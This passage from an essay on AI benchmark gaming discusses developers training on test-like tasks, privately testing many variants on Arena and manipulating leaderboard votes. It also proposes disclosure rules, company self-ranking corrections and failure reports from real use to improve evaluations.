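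A rule about task training would need more careful wording. The same post quotes Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, who said it was "simply not true" that Meta had trained on test sets. A developer could truthfully say this even if it had trained on many imitations of the test items. A useful rule would require developers to disclose which benchmarks they used to choose their data, and whether they built or bought tasks in a benchmark's format. It would also require them to disclose how many versions they tested before release, since Singh and colleagues found that one company had privately tested 27 on Arena.

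A rule requiring companies to report how they prepared for a benchmark wouldn't prevent task training, but it would help readers decide how much to trust a score. Companies would object to revealing trade secrets. If readers discount the scores of companies that report their preparation, other companies have a reason to say as little as possible. An auditor would therefore need access to a company's experimental records.

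### Measuring results in use

Benchmarks would matter less if buyers could see how well models do real work. In the two-task example, better information about real work would raise ρ, the developer's reward for task 2, and so reduce specific training. But results from real work take time to collect and also depend on the users and their tools.

Votes by users are quicker to collect, but companies can influence them without improving a model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that a model could rise from 19th to 4th place when ten copies of a carefully chosen model were added to the ranking, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

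Companies can also enter several near-identical models and hope one gets a lucky score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a correction that requires each company to rank its own models. If it ranks A above B, then B's score can't exceed A's, so the company gains nothing if B gets lucky. But a company might lie about the order. Suppose neither model can win the overall leaderboard, but B could win a separate one for open models. An unlucky score for A would limit B's score, so the company may prefer to rank B first even if it knows A is better. The paper therefore considers a version that overrides the company's ranking once there are enough votes to be confident about the order.

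Evidence from use can also help evaluators decide what to test. Truong and colleagues suggest using reports of failures that existing benchmarks didn't predict. If many users complained that models miscalculated payroll, for example, an evaluator could add payroll tasks to its pool. A developer that wanted to anticipate the next test would then have good reason to fix the problems its users were reporting.
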